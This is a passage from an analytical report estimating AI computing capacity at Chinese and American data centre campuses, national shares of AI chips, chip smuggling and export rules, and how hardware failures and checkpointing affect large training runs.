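| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

Alibaba's 169 MW site in Zhangbei is the extreme case because of its chips, which Epoch AI believes are H20s. Nvidia made the H20 for China and reduced its computing speed to comply with American export controls. Globaia's copy of the data lists 213,211 chips at the site, which works out at about 0.15 H100e and 790 watts per chip, including overheads. A B200 needs 2.6 times as much power but is 17 times as fast. The 28 MW site in Dalton has 12,750 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which give it slightly more computing capacity than Zhangbei.

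Huawei's Ascend 910C has a computing speed of about 0.76 H100 equivalents. That is less than a third of a B200's speed, but the 910C needs roughly two thirds to three quarters as much power. A Chinese campus of 910Cs therefore has less than half the computing capacity of a B200 campus with the same power supply.

The gap between Bayin Ulanqab and Horinger deserves less weight. Both mainly use the 910C, and the few thousand older chips at Horinger explain little of the difference. Epoch AI evidently estimates more power per chip at Horinger, so the difference of around 15% may reflect its assumptions more than real differences between the sites.

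For the same reason, none of these ratios independently measures efficiency. For all three Chinese sites, Epoch AI estimated the power first and then inferred the chips from that. If Alibaba has installed newer chips at Zhangbei, for instance, the campus could have several times the listed computing capacity with no visible change to its cooling.

### Horinger, building by building

Horinger is the Chinese campus with the fullest published analysis. Its three zones are in the Horinger New Area, near Hohhot, where satellite images show that developers demolished villages to make room. Huawei documents mention that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which the company designed mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye therefore think a large part of the campus is for AI, although it probably serves many kinds of customer.

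The estimate excludes the North zone, which has little cooling, and covers four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. The cooling model gave a total of 286 MW for these four. Epoch AI's directory entry for the same campus lists 170 MW, rising to 216 MW when the fourth building opens.

Two adjustments account for the difference. The first is that the 170 MW leaves out the fourth building, which has not started. The second is rack occupancy, the share of the cabinets that hold equipment. Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of each building by the rate reported for the New Area, about 76%:

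286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

The result matches the directory's 216 MW to within rounding. The next table shows each increase recorded in the directory divided by 0.76, which gives the capacity before that adjustment.

| Building and zone | Start of operation | IT power in directory (MW) | Before occupancy adjustment (MW) | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, West | June 2025 | 42 | 55 | 19,000 |
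| 4, South | May 2026 | 45 | 59 | 22,000 |
| 5, South | August 2026 | 83 | 109 | 40,000 |
| 2, West | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 | 61 | 23,000 |
| All four | | 216 | 284 | 104,000 |

The dates for Buildings 1, 4 and 5 come from images. Building 1 had some cooling fans turning in June 2025 and water vapour visible above its cooling towers in March 2026. Building 4 had cooling towers but no vapour that month, and a crane still stood over it. By 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Building 5 had moving fans on 18 August. For Building 2, Epoch AI used a local government notice that the developer had filed for completion around 23 September, and added three months for installing servers.

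Moving fans show that a building is producing heat but not how full it is, so some allowance for empty racks makes sense. The 76% figure is a weak basis for that allowance, because it describes the whole New Area, and Huawei's AI halls could be fuller or emptier. Applying it also makes Horinger's power figure inconsistent with others in the directory. Abilene's 824 MW, for example, is eight buildings at 103 MW each, with no deduction for empty racks. Calculated the same way, the three running buildings at Horinger would have about 224 MW, slightly more than Bayin Ulanqab.

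To get from power to chips, the analysts used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that a chip starts work four months after its sale. That gave a mixture of 910C chips and older 910B chips in Building 1, and only 910Cs in the others. The three running buildings would hold about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B. The 910Cs supply nearly all of the 81,000 H100e:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e

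(The 0.76 here is the speed of a 910C relative to an H100. It equals the occupancy rate by coincidence.) Cottier and Bye checked whether Huawei could have supplied that many chips. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken about 11% of them. Cottier and Bye consider that share plausible for one of the largest sites in the country.

Epoch AI's usual error in estimating power would account for only part of the Horinger campus's 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. If 80% of power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4, then about 90% should fall within a factor of 1.54, on the same bell-curve assumption as before. That would give a range of 53,000 to 125,000 H100e. The published interval is wider at both ends, as expected, because the chip type and occupancy are also uncertain. Filling every rack in the three buildings would raise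 the central estimate to about 107,000 H100e, well inside the published interval. The directory separately projects 141,000 H100e for early 2028, which happens to match the top of the interval.

Cottier and Bye's headline comparison, that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, is already out of date. They compared Horinger's 81,000 H100e with 1,112,000 at Colossus 2, Epoch AI's estimate from August. By the end of November the estimate for Colossus 2 had reached 1,475,000:

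81,000 ÷ 1,475,000 ≈ 5.5%

Given the interval for Horinger, the share could be anywhere from 2.4% to 9.6%. It will return to about 7% when Building 2 opens if Colossus 2 has not grown by then. Colossus 2 now has 18 times Horinger's computing capacity, up from 14 times. It has 7.3 times the power, and its better chips yield 2.5 times as much computation per megawatt, so its larger size accounts for more of the gap than its chips do.

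### What is under construction and what companies have only announced

The American pipeline is larger and better documented. Epoch AI ranks Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin first by planned capacity at 2,263 MW, followed by New Carlisle at 1,925 MW, Stargate New Mexico at 1,750 MW, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana at 1,632 MW and Colossus 2 at 1,531 MW. Together they would have 9.1 GW. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach its planned capacity in 2027 and the others in 2028.

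These projections can be firmer for some parts of a site than for others. Colossus 2 gained 300 MW between August and November, about half of the expansion Epoch AI had forecast by early 2027. New Carlisle needs 14 more buildings to reach its total. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) takes the planned power from an air-quality permit filed in May, and bases the completion date of March 2028 on foundations visible that month. But the same record describes the land as still bare in an image from 3 June. If that description is right, the completion date is probably too early.

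Some of the largest projects in China are known only from press reports or from their developers. The table separates operating sites, sites under construction and less firm plans. It includes the American campuses for size comparison.

| Project | Running | Under construction | Announced or reported only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | Further buildings, to reach 700 MW by late 2027 or early 2028 | Part of a 10 GW programme to 2036 |
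| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 46 MW awaiting servers; 135 MW due in 2028 | As many as 50 buildings |
| Envision Galaxy | 120 MW | Rest of an 800 MW plan | 2 GW in total |
| Z.ai campus | Part of a reported 1 GW | Buildings reportedly complete | Full operation |
| DeepSeek campus | None reported | Reportedly under way | At least 160,000 chips |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | Further buildings, to reach 1,925 MW in 2028 | |
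| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | Third building, to reach 1,531 MW in 2027 | |

Accounts of Galaxy, another campus in Ulanqab, differ widely. In *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the campus as complete and in operation on 6 August. Its developer, the energy company Envision, said that no other data centre could produce as many tokens (the units of text that language models generate), and gave a planned total of 2 GW. A SemiAnalysis team visited in September and reported in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) that Envision had delivered a first phase of 120 MW within a year, at a fifth of American costs, and that the rest was a busy construction site. They put the plan at up to 800 MW of IT capacity. The 2 GW may include later phases or something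 other than IT power, but the 120 MW delivered is 6% of it.

Galaxy's stated capacity of 800 MW is about the same as Abilene's. If Envision's customers fill all of it with 910Cs, the campus would have 380,000 to 450,000 H100e, based on the ratios in the first table. That is less than half of what Abilene has now.

The evidence is thinner for the reported gigawatt campus of Z.ai, a Chinese developer of language models. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report that the company has finished building the site and switched part of it on. Bloomberg cited one unnamed person, who did not identify the chip supplier, though Z.ai's earlier training runs point to Huawei. A gigawatt of IT power could run roughly 630,000 to 730,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, or 70 to 80% of all the 910Cs it had sold by March. Huawei has sold more chips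 since then, and newer models are arriving, but Z.ai would compete for them with every other large Chinese buyer. The part now running is probably a small fraction of the total.

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), people familiar with the project say DeepSeek will install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI expects the same chip in Building 6 at Horinger, where about 76,000 of them would add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW. At the same ratios, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would provide about 78,000 H100e and need about 280 MW. That is a large site for China, but reaching a gigawatt would take several times as many chips.

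Building 6 is projected to provide about 270 H100e per megawatt, well below the 480 of the buildings already running at Horinger, so newer Huawei chips may not close the efficiency gap.

The Chinese campuses in the table, plus Zhangbei, would have about 3.3 GW of IT power if everything listed were built except VNET's wider programme, the 50 buildings at Horinger and Galaxy's growth beyond 800 MW. If Galaxy and Z.ai use the 910C, they would have 1.5 or 1.6 million H100e in total, about as much as Colossus 2 has today with 1.25 GW.

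The best-documented Chinese expansion, at Bayin Ulanqab, should reach 700 MW in September 2027 at the earliest, about 18 months after New Carlisle passed that level. Beyond that, VNET plans three clusters of around a gigawatt or more each by 2036.

### Whether China's count is low because its sites are hard to see

China may have few entries because outsiders have missed most of its campuses. Globaia says the count of three Chinese sites among 86 reflects the limits of what open sources can verify, and warns against reading it as a claim about where companies are building. Epoch AI also began the database with American sites only, so a country's count partly reflects how long and how hard analysts have looked.

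There is direct evidence of sites beyond the four recorded campuses. Galaxy's first phase is above 100 MW, and Tan and colleagues cite a local report of 22 data centre projects in the surrounding industrial zone, with nearly 30,000 construction workers. Some of those projects may be small or have little to do with AI, but 22 in a single city zone is a large number compared with four recorded in the whole country.

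Huawei's chip sales support the same conclusion. At 0.76 H100e per chip, Bayin Ulanqab and Horinger together would hold about 270,000 Huawei 910C chips, or about 30% of those sold by March. Even if Wuhu holds as many as Bayin Ulanqab, more than half of the chips sold would be outside these three sites, although some may be in data centres below 100 MW.

However, Cottier and Bye report that Epoch AI searched broadly for AI data centres across China's major hubs, then reviewed several leading candidates in detail. Of those, only Bayin Ulanqab and Wuhu seemed likely to equal or exceed Horinger. Galaxy's absence from that short list does not suggest that the search failed, because at the ratios for the 910C, its 120 MW would provide 57,000 to 67,000 H100e, less than Horinger has.

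The analysts were searching for the sites with the most computing capacity, though, not for every site above 100 MW. To match Horinger's computing capacity, a campus would need about 145 to 170 MW with 910Cs, or about 430 MW with H20s. China could therefore have many campuses between 100 and 150 MW, or larger ones with weak chips, that the analysts correctly left off their list. Zhangbei is one example, with nearly the same power as Horinger but well under half the computing capacity.

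A hidden Chinese campus as large as the largest American one is much less plausible. To equal Colossus 2 with 910Cs, a Chinese company would need 1.9 million of them, more than twice as many as Huawei had sold by March, and at least 2.6 GW of IT power. That is nearly 12 times the power of Bayin Ulanqab, and the cooling equipment would be clearly visible from orbit. A campus using smuggled or imported Nvidia chips would need less space and power, but it would still need over a gigawatt to match Colossus 2. Poor visibility could well explain much of the difference in the number of sites, but it is a weak explanation for the difference in size between the two countries' largest campuses.

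## What chip sales, customs records and official totals say about national shares

Satellite images may miss some data centres, but analysts can still estimate each country's share of AI computing capacity from chip sales and customs records. A handful of companies supply the chips and report their sales, and most chips cross at least one border on the way to a data centre. Estimates for the United States agree fairly well, at 70 to 80% of the world total, while those for China range from about 5% to 15%. The estimates for China differ partly because some count the chips inside the country and others count the chips that Chinese companies own. Neither kind of estimate shows who uses the chips.

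### Following chips through customs

Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, which means joining the processor and its memory into one finished unit. Epoch AI used this bottleneck to trace chips through customs records, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). In simplified form, the logic for each country is:

chips that stayed = imports + domestic production − exports

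The last term matters because a chip can pass through several countries. A server assembled in Malaysia for a customer in Texas should count only towards the American total.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published on 27 October 2026, reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and is estimated at 78% for the first half of 2026.

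China does better in a simple count of chips, with about 18% of them. If 18% of the chips provide 10% of the capacity, the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

Customs records use codes too broad to separate AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware noted when covering a surge of shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia in 2025. Shippers also file false declarations. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

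Exporting and importing countries both record trade, so a false export declaration can show up as a mismatch between their figures. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, although it could also reflect differences in how countries record goods that travel through a third place.

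### Counting chips by owner

Estimates of who owns AI chips start from sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes a dataset of shipments by the major chip designers, which Epoch AI builds from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announces a second dataset that divides those chips among their buyers.

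By this method, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Two comparisons in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, lead to the same share. It equates 300,000 H100e with about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made, so the legal total was about 1.2 million. It also equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3% of the world's stock, which makes the world total about 22 million:

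1.2 million ÷ 22 million ≈ 5.5%

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% at the same date, up from 63% in early 2024. xAI, which developed the Colossus campuses, held about another 3%. American companies therefore owned at least 74%, before counting cloud companies such as CoreWeave. This is slightly more than the 72% located in the United States according to customs records, which is what we would expect if American companies keep some of their chips abroad. But the two figures cover different periods, and a two-point gap could easily be estimation error.

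Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's biggest users of AI chips, appear to have almost none. The dates also run a little early, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. The chips may not start work for weeks or months after that.

### The older sample of known clusters

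Before these datasets existed, the usual source for national shares was a list of individual clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance on its list and China 15%, but the list covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025.

A share from such a small sample is only right if the sample covers every country equally well. If the compilers found Chinese clusters half as often as clusters elsewhere, China's true share was about 26%, not the 15% in the sample. If they found them twice as often, it was about 8%. The customs and ownership estimates suggest that 15% was too high, although China's share may also have fallen since.

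The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data in a note on AI and trade, and warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. This is sound advice for the amount of computing in China, but China's share could still be below 15%, because the data also missed most American capacity.

| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity by location, from customs and domestic production | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% |
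| Capacity by owner, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | at least 74% | just over 5% |
| Capacity by location, from known clusters | March 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

### How much smuggling adds

Epoch AI's smuggling study explains much of the difference between the 5% and 10% figures for China's share. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The analysts used two methods to estimate the number.

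On the supply side, the listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Prosecutors and journalists have not shown that all of these chips reached China, and the model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's did.

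The analysts then allowed for undetected smuggling. They assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, and got a median of 530,000 H100e. This assumption is the weakest part of the estimate. They considered detection rates from 10% to 80%, and the total varies eightfold across that range.

The other estimate started from the grey market inside China, where reselling the chips is legal and reporters can find sellers fairly easily. The analysts multiplied the number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000). They also assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. This gave 700,000 H100e. The two estimates are close, but both use some of the same cases, and their intervals are so wide that a large disagreement would have been hard to detect.

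Adding smuggled chips to China's legal total raises its share considerably. The world total stays at 22 million because Nvidia's sales figures already include these chips under other buyers' names.

| Smuggled chips counted (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Share of world | Smuggled part of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 5.5% | 0% |
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.5 million | 7% | 19% |
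| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 8.5% | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.8 million | 13% | 57% |

The median estimate of smuggling accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the ownership figure and the customs figure. Customs data may already include some of the smuggled hardware, as China's record of servers from Malaysia suggests. The rest of the gap could come from the different periods the two figures cover or from errors in either method.

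Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites a figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. That agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents, which corresponds to about 466,000 chips because many of them are faster than an H100.

More recent evidence suggests a higher figure. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced chips through six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the volume. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China total more than 1.5 GW. Assuming that is IT power, it equals about 1 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 1.8 million if all were B200s. Both are above Epoch AI's median, but the 1.5 GW figure dates from December 2026, so it could include almost a year more of smuggling.

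### Chips in one place, users in another

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models back to China.

Customs records would place those chips in Malaysia, and an ownership count would assign them to whoever ran the data centre. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also excludes them, since no chip entered China. A Chinese developer renting a 100 MW campus of B200s in Malaysia would have about 120,000 H100e, as much as the largest Chinese campus with a published estimate, but China's share would not change in any of the tables above.

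This was generally legal until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the legal position to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, concluded that selling access to computing power was not an export. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

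The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad that provides "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Suppliers also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier meets reporting requirements.

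"Significant" turns out to be a low bar. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is:

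12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

760 H100s need about 1.1 MW of IT power, including overheads. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several buildings, because the rule counts data centres together if they share resources over a network.

The rule depends on what a supplier knows about the end use, so it is hard to enforce against a customer who hides its ownership. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The rule could have a large effect on Chinese developers but would hardly change the estimates of national shares, because if a Chinese tenant leaves a data centre in Malaysia, the chips stay there and keep the same owner.

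A stockpile in Hong Kong shows how much the answers to the three questions can differ. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing applications to export some chips with a TPP below 21,000 to China case by case. Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, is under that limit, while the B200 exceeds it at about 40,000. By early March Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese orders, then reportedly halted production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, according to the think tank IFP.

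*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland. They are equivalent to half of China's legal stock at the end of 2025, but nobody is using them while they remain in storage. Depending on the terms of sale, Chinese companies may already own them. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Hong Kong keeps its own trade statistics.

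### Why official exaflops do not convert directly

The Chinese government states computing capacity in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official total of 788 exaflops by June 2025. Converting this total to H100e means dividing it by the rated speed of an H100, which depends on how many bits each number has and whether the rating assumes sparsity.

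| If the 788 exaflops are in | Speed of one H100 (petaFLOPS) | Equivalent in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, without sparsity | 0.99 | about 800,000 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, with sparsity | 1.98 | about 400,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, without sparsity | 1.98 | about 400,000 |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 0.067 | about 12 million |

Tao labels the total as 16-bit, which rules out the last two rows. The resulting 400,000 to 800,000 H100e is plausible next to the 1.2 million that China had legally acquired six months later. The comparison does not confirm the estimate, because an official total may include chips that a sales dataset leaves out, such as older or smaller processors, and may omit private clusters that nobody reported. Even a perfect inventory would not convert exactly, because Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed of chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. Each of those chips therefore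 counts for half as many H100e as it would in a comparison made entirely in 16-bit.

Computing targets often omit the number format. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, attributes the 9,800-exaflop target to China's industry ministry but does not give the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the target would equal about 10 million H100e, less than half the world's total at the end of 2025. In 8-bit arithmetic, it would equal 5 million.

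### Totals for all data centres

Forecasts in gigawatts usually cover every kind of data centre. In one such forecast, the United States reaches 118 GW in 2030. Many of those buildings will run websites, store files or process payments, and the total may also include power for cooling. Converting all 118 GW at the 1,200 H100e per megawatt of a current B200 campus would therefore overstate AI capacity, giving over 140 million H100e, more than six times the world's stock at the end of 2025. Such a forecast is of little use for estimating AI training capacity without an estimate of the AI share and a definition of what the gigawatts cover.

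The power of AI chips alone is much smaller. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the chips' rated power at just over 10 GW worldwide in January 2026, before companies had reported on the last quarter of 2025. The data centres around them would draw about 20 GW.

Comparing two countries by total data centre capacity is even harder, because published estimates for China alone vary fifteenfold. That spread is about twice the sevenfold gap in AI capacity that the customs data show between the two countries.

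Counts of facilities are the least informative measure of national shares, because a small server hall and a gigawatt campus each count as one. According to a report by the insurer Allianz Trade, cited in The Asset, the United States has 5,427 operational data centres, 45% of the world's. That is far below the American share of AI computing, presumably because ordinary data centres are spread more evenly around the world.

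Counting only AI clusters can also misstate national shares. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by a data centre company, lists 230 clusters in China, more than in any other country, but places China seventh, behind India, which has eight clusters. It lists 629,000 chips and 289 MW for China, or 460 watts per chip. Even Nvidia's slow H20 needs about 790 watts including its share of the server's power, so the ranking probably omits the power of many Chinese clusters.

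### Whether China's electricity can close the gap

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and this plentiful power makes inefficient chips such as Huawei's 910C more tolerable. Chinese developers can also build quickly, as Envision did at Galaxy, while large American projects can wait years for a grid connection.

Estimates of China's chip stock weaken the argument that this will close the gap, because they suggest that China is not short of power for its chips and won't be soon. If all of China's 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, had run as inefficiently as those at Horinger, they would have needed about 4 GW of IT power, or 5.5 GW with cooling, which is less than half a percent of China's average generation. China could have run several times as many chips if it had been able to get them.

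China is much further behind in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory, because export controls restrict the steps that would let it expand fastest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than China's whole stock at the end of 2025.

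Matching that one quarter with 910Cs would take about 2.6 million chips, nearly three times as many as Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. They would need about 4 GW of IT power, again a fraction of a percent of China's electricity generation.

Power shortages could hold back the United States, but they would have to be extreme to bring it level with China. If American and other buyers could power only a quarter of Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei's production would still be less than 16% of what they installed. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) also found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the build-out in 2026. Individual American projects still wait for grid connections, but as long as buyers elsewhere can power the remaining chips, those delays affect where chips are installed more than how many run.

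The forecast for China does not show it catching up either. Tao cites a projection by the market research firm IDC that Chinese AI capacity will grow from 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025 to 2,782 in 2028, a 2.7-fold increase in three years. Worldwide, the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold every year. IDC's projection is more than a year old and may be too low, but it would have to be far too low for China's share to rise.

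China's electricity supply would matter much more if its companies could buy foreign chips freely. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would need about 900 MW of IT power, which Chinese developers could probably supply faster than American developers. Whether they get to do so depends on Chinese import approvals and US export licences.

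## How failures and site outages interrupt training: the records and the arithmetic

A synchronous training run needs all its chips at every step, so a single broken memory module can stop a hundred thousand GPUs. Large runs stop several times a day because of such faults, and developers have become good at restarting them. Power and cooling failures that shut down a whole campus are much rarer, but some have lasted days.

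### What the failure logs record

The best-known log is from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. Later papers often quote a shorter interval, such as the 2.7 hours in *TrainMover* (2024), which seems to come from dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, notes that about 78% of the unexpected interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, which works out to about one every four hours.

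Multiplying the interval between interruptions by the number of chips makes runs of different sizes comparable. For Llama 3, 16,384 chips × 3.1 hours is about 50,700 chip-hours, or 5.8 chip-years per interruption. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, which is a similar rate per chip.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent log, from a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The table assumes eight GPUs per server, the usual number for H100s.

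| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Chip-years per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cluster (*From Detection to Recovery*) | 504 | 78 hours | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Meta at the largest scale | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

At Llama 3's failure rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 30 minutes, and at the rate of Meta's later job, every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the real interval at 18 minutes, so failures grew faster than the number of GPUs. Part of the reason may be that very large runs need equipment that smaller ones do not, such as links between buildings. Even reliable network links could cause that many failures. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link in a 100,000-GPU cluster lasted five years on average, the first failure would still come within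 half an hour.

GPU memory caused 23% of the 678 interruptions in Meta's later log, and devices on the servers' internal connections caused 18%. Cooling caused only two. Such logs are therefore good evidence about chips and servers but contain almost nothing about site outages.

Some faults slow or corrupt a training run without stopping it. *MCCL* cites a finding that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and in a synchronous run every chip slows to the pace of the worst link. A faulty chip can also produce wrong numbers without any error message. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions with numerical causes to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped to enormous values. Any copy of the model saved after such an error contains it, so developers need to keep older copies too.

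### Restarting from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the run needs to continue: the parameters, the optimiser's running averages and the position in the training data. After a failure, software has to detect the fault, isolate the faulty machine, bring in a replacement, reconnect all the chips and load the last checkpoint. The run then repeats the steps it had completed since that checkpoint.

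Finding the fault can take longer than fixing it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 55,000 incidents in ByteDance's training jobs over three months. When a failure produced a clear error message, the system detected it within about a minute and took another 2 to 15 minutes to find the faulty machine. Hangs without an error message take longer to detect, because standard communication software waits 30 or 60 minutes before timing out. Engineers spent over an hour and a half diagnosing one such hang, and more than eight hours running tests to find GPUs that were miscalculating. Deliberate restarts to change the code or data made up 17% of the incidents.

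Reconnecting the GPUs takes longer as a run grows. In Meta's tests it took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding replacement machines could take up to five minutes, though keeping spares on standby made this much faster. The first step after a restart also took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart at 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time, compared with 95 to 97% for the 32,000-GPU job.

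These percentages are close to goodput, the share of available computing time that produces useful training progress. ByteDance reports an "effective training time ratio" of 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. This ratio divides productive hours by total hours, regardless of how many chips were working. A run that continued without a quarter of its chips could have a ratio of 100%, but its goodput would be 75%.

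Restarts used to be much slower. When the BigScience project trained its BLOOM model on 384 GPUs, each hardware failure destroyed an average of 1.5 hours of work, and recovery took another 5 to 10 hours, according to *L4* (2025). The 1.5-hour average is consistent with saving a checkpoint every three hours.

### How often to save

Saving often wastes time on saving, while saving rarely means repeating more work after each failure. The best interval depends on the time it takes to save (C) and the mean time between failures (M). If the run saves after every T minutes of training and each restart takes R minutes, then:

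share of time lost ≈ C/T + T/(2M) + R/M

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 minutes of progress. The last is the restart, which does not depend on T. The loss is smallest where the derivative with respect to T is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2CM)

If a run fails every three hours, as Llama 3's did, and each save pauses it for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 0.5 × 180) ≈ 13.4 minutes. The table adds a restart time of 15 minutes, the value Vashishtha uses in a similar example.

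| Minutes between checkpoints | Saving | Repeated work | Restarts | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
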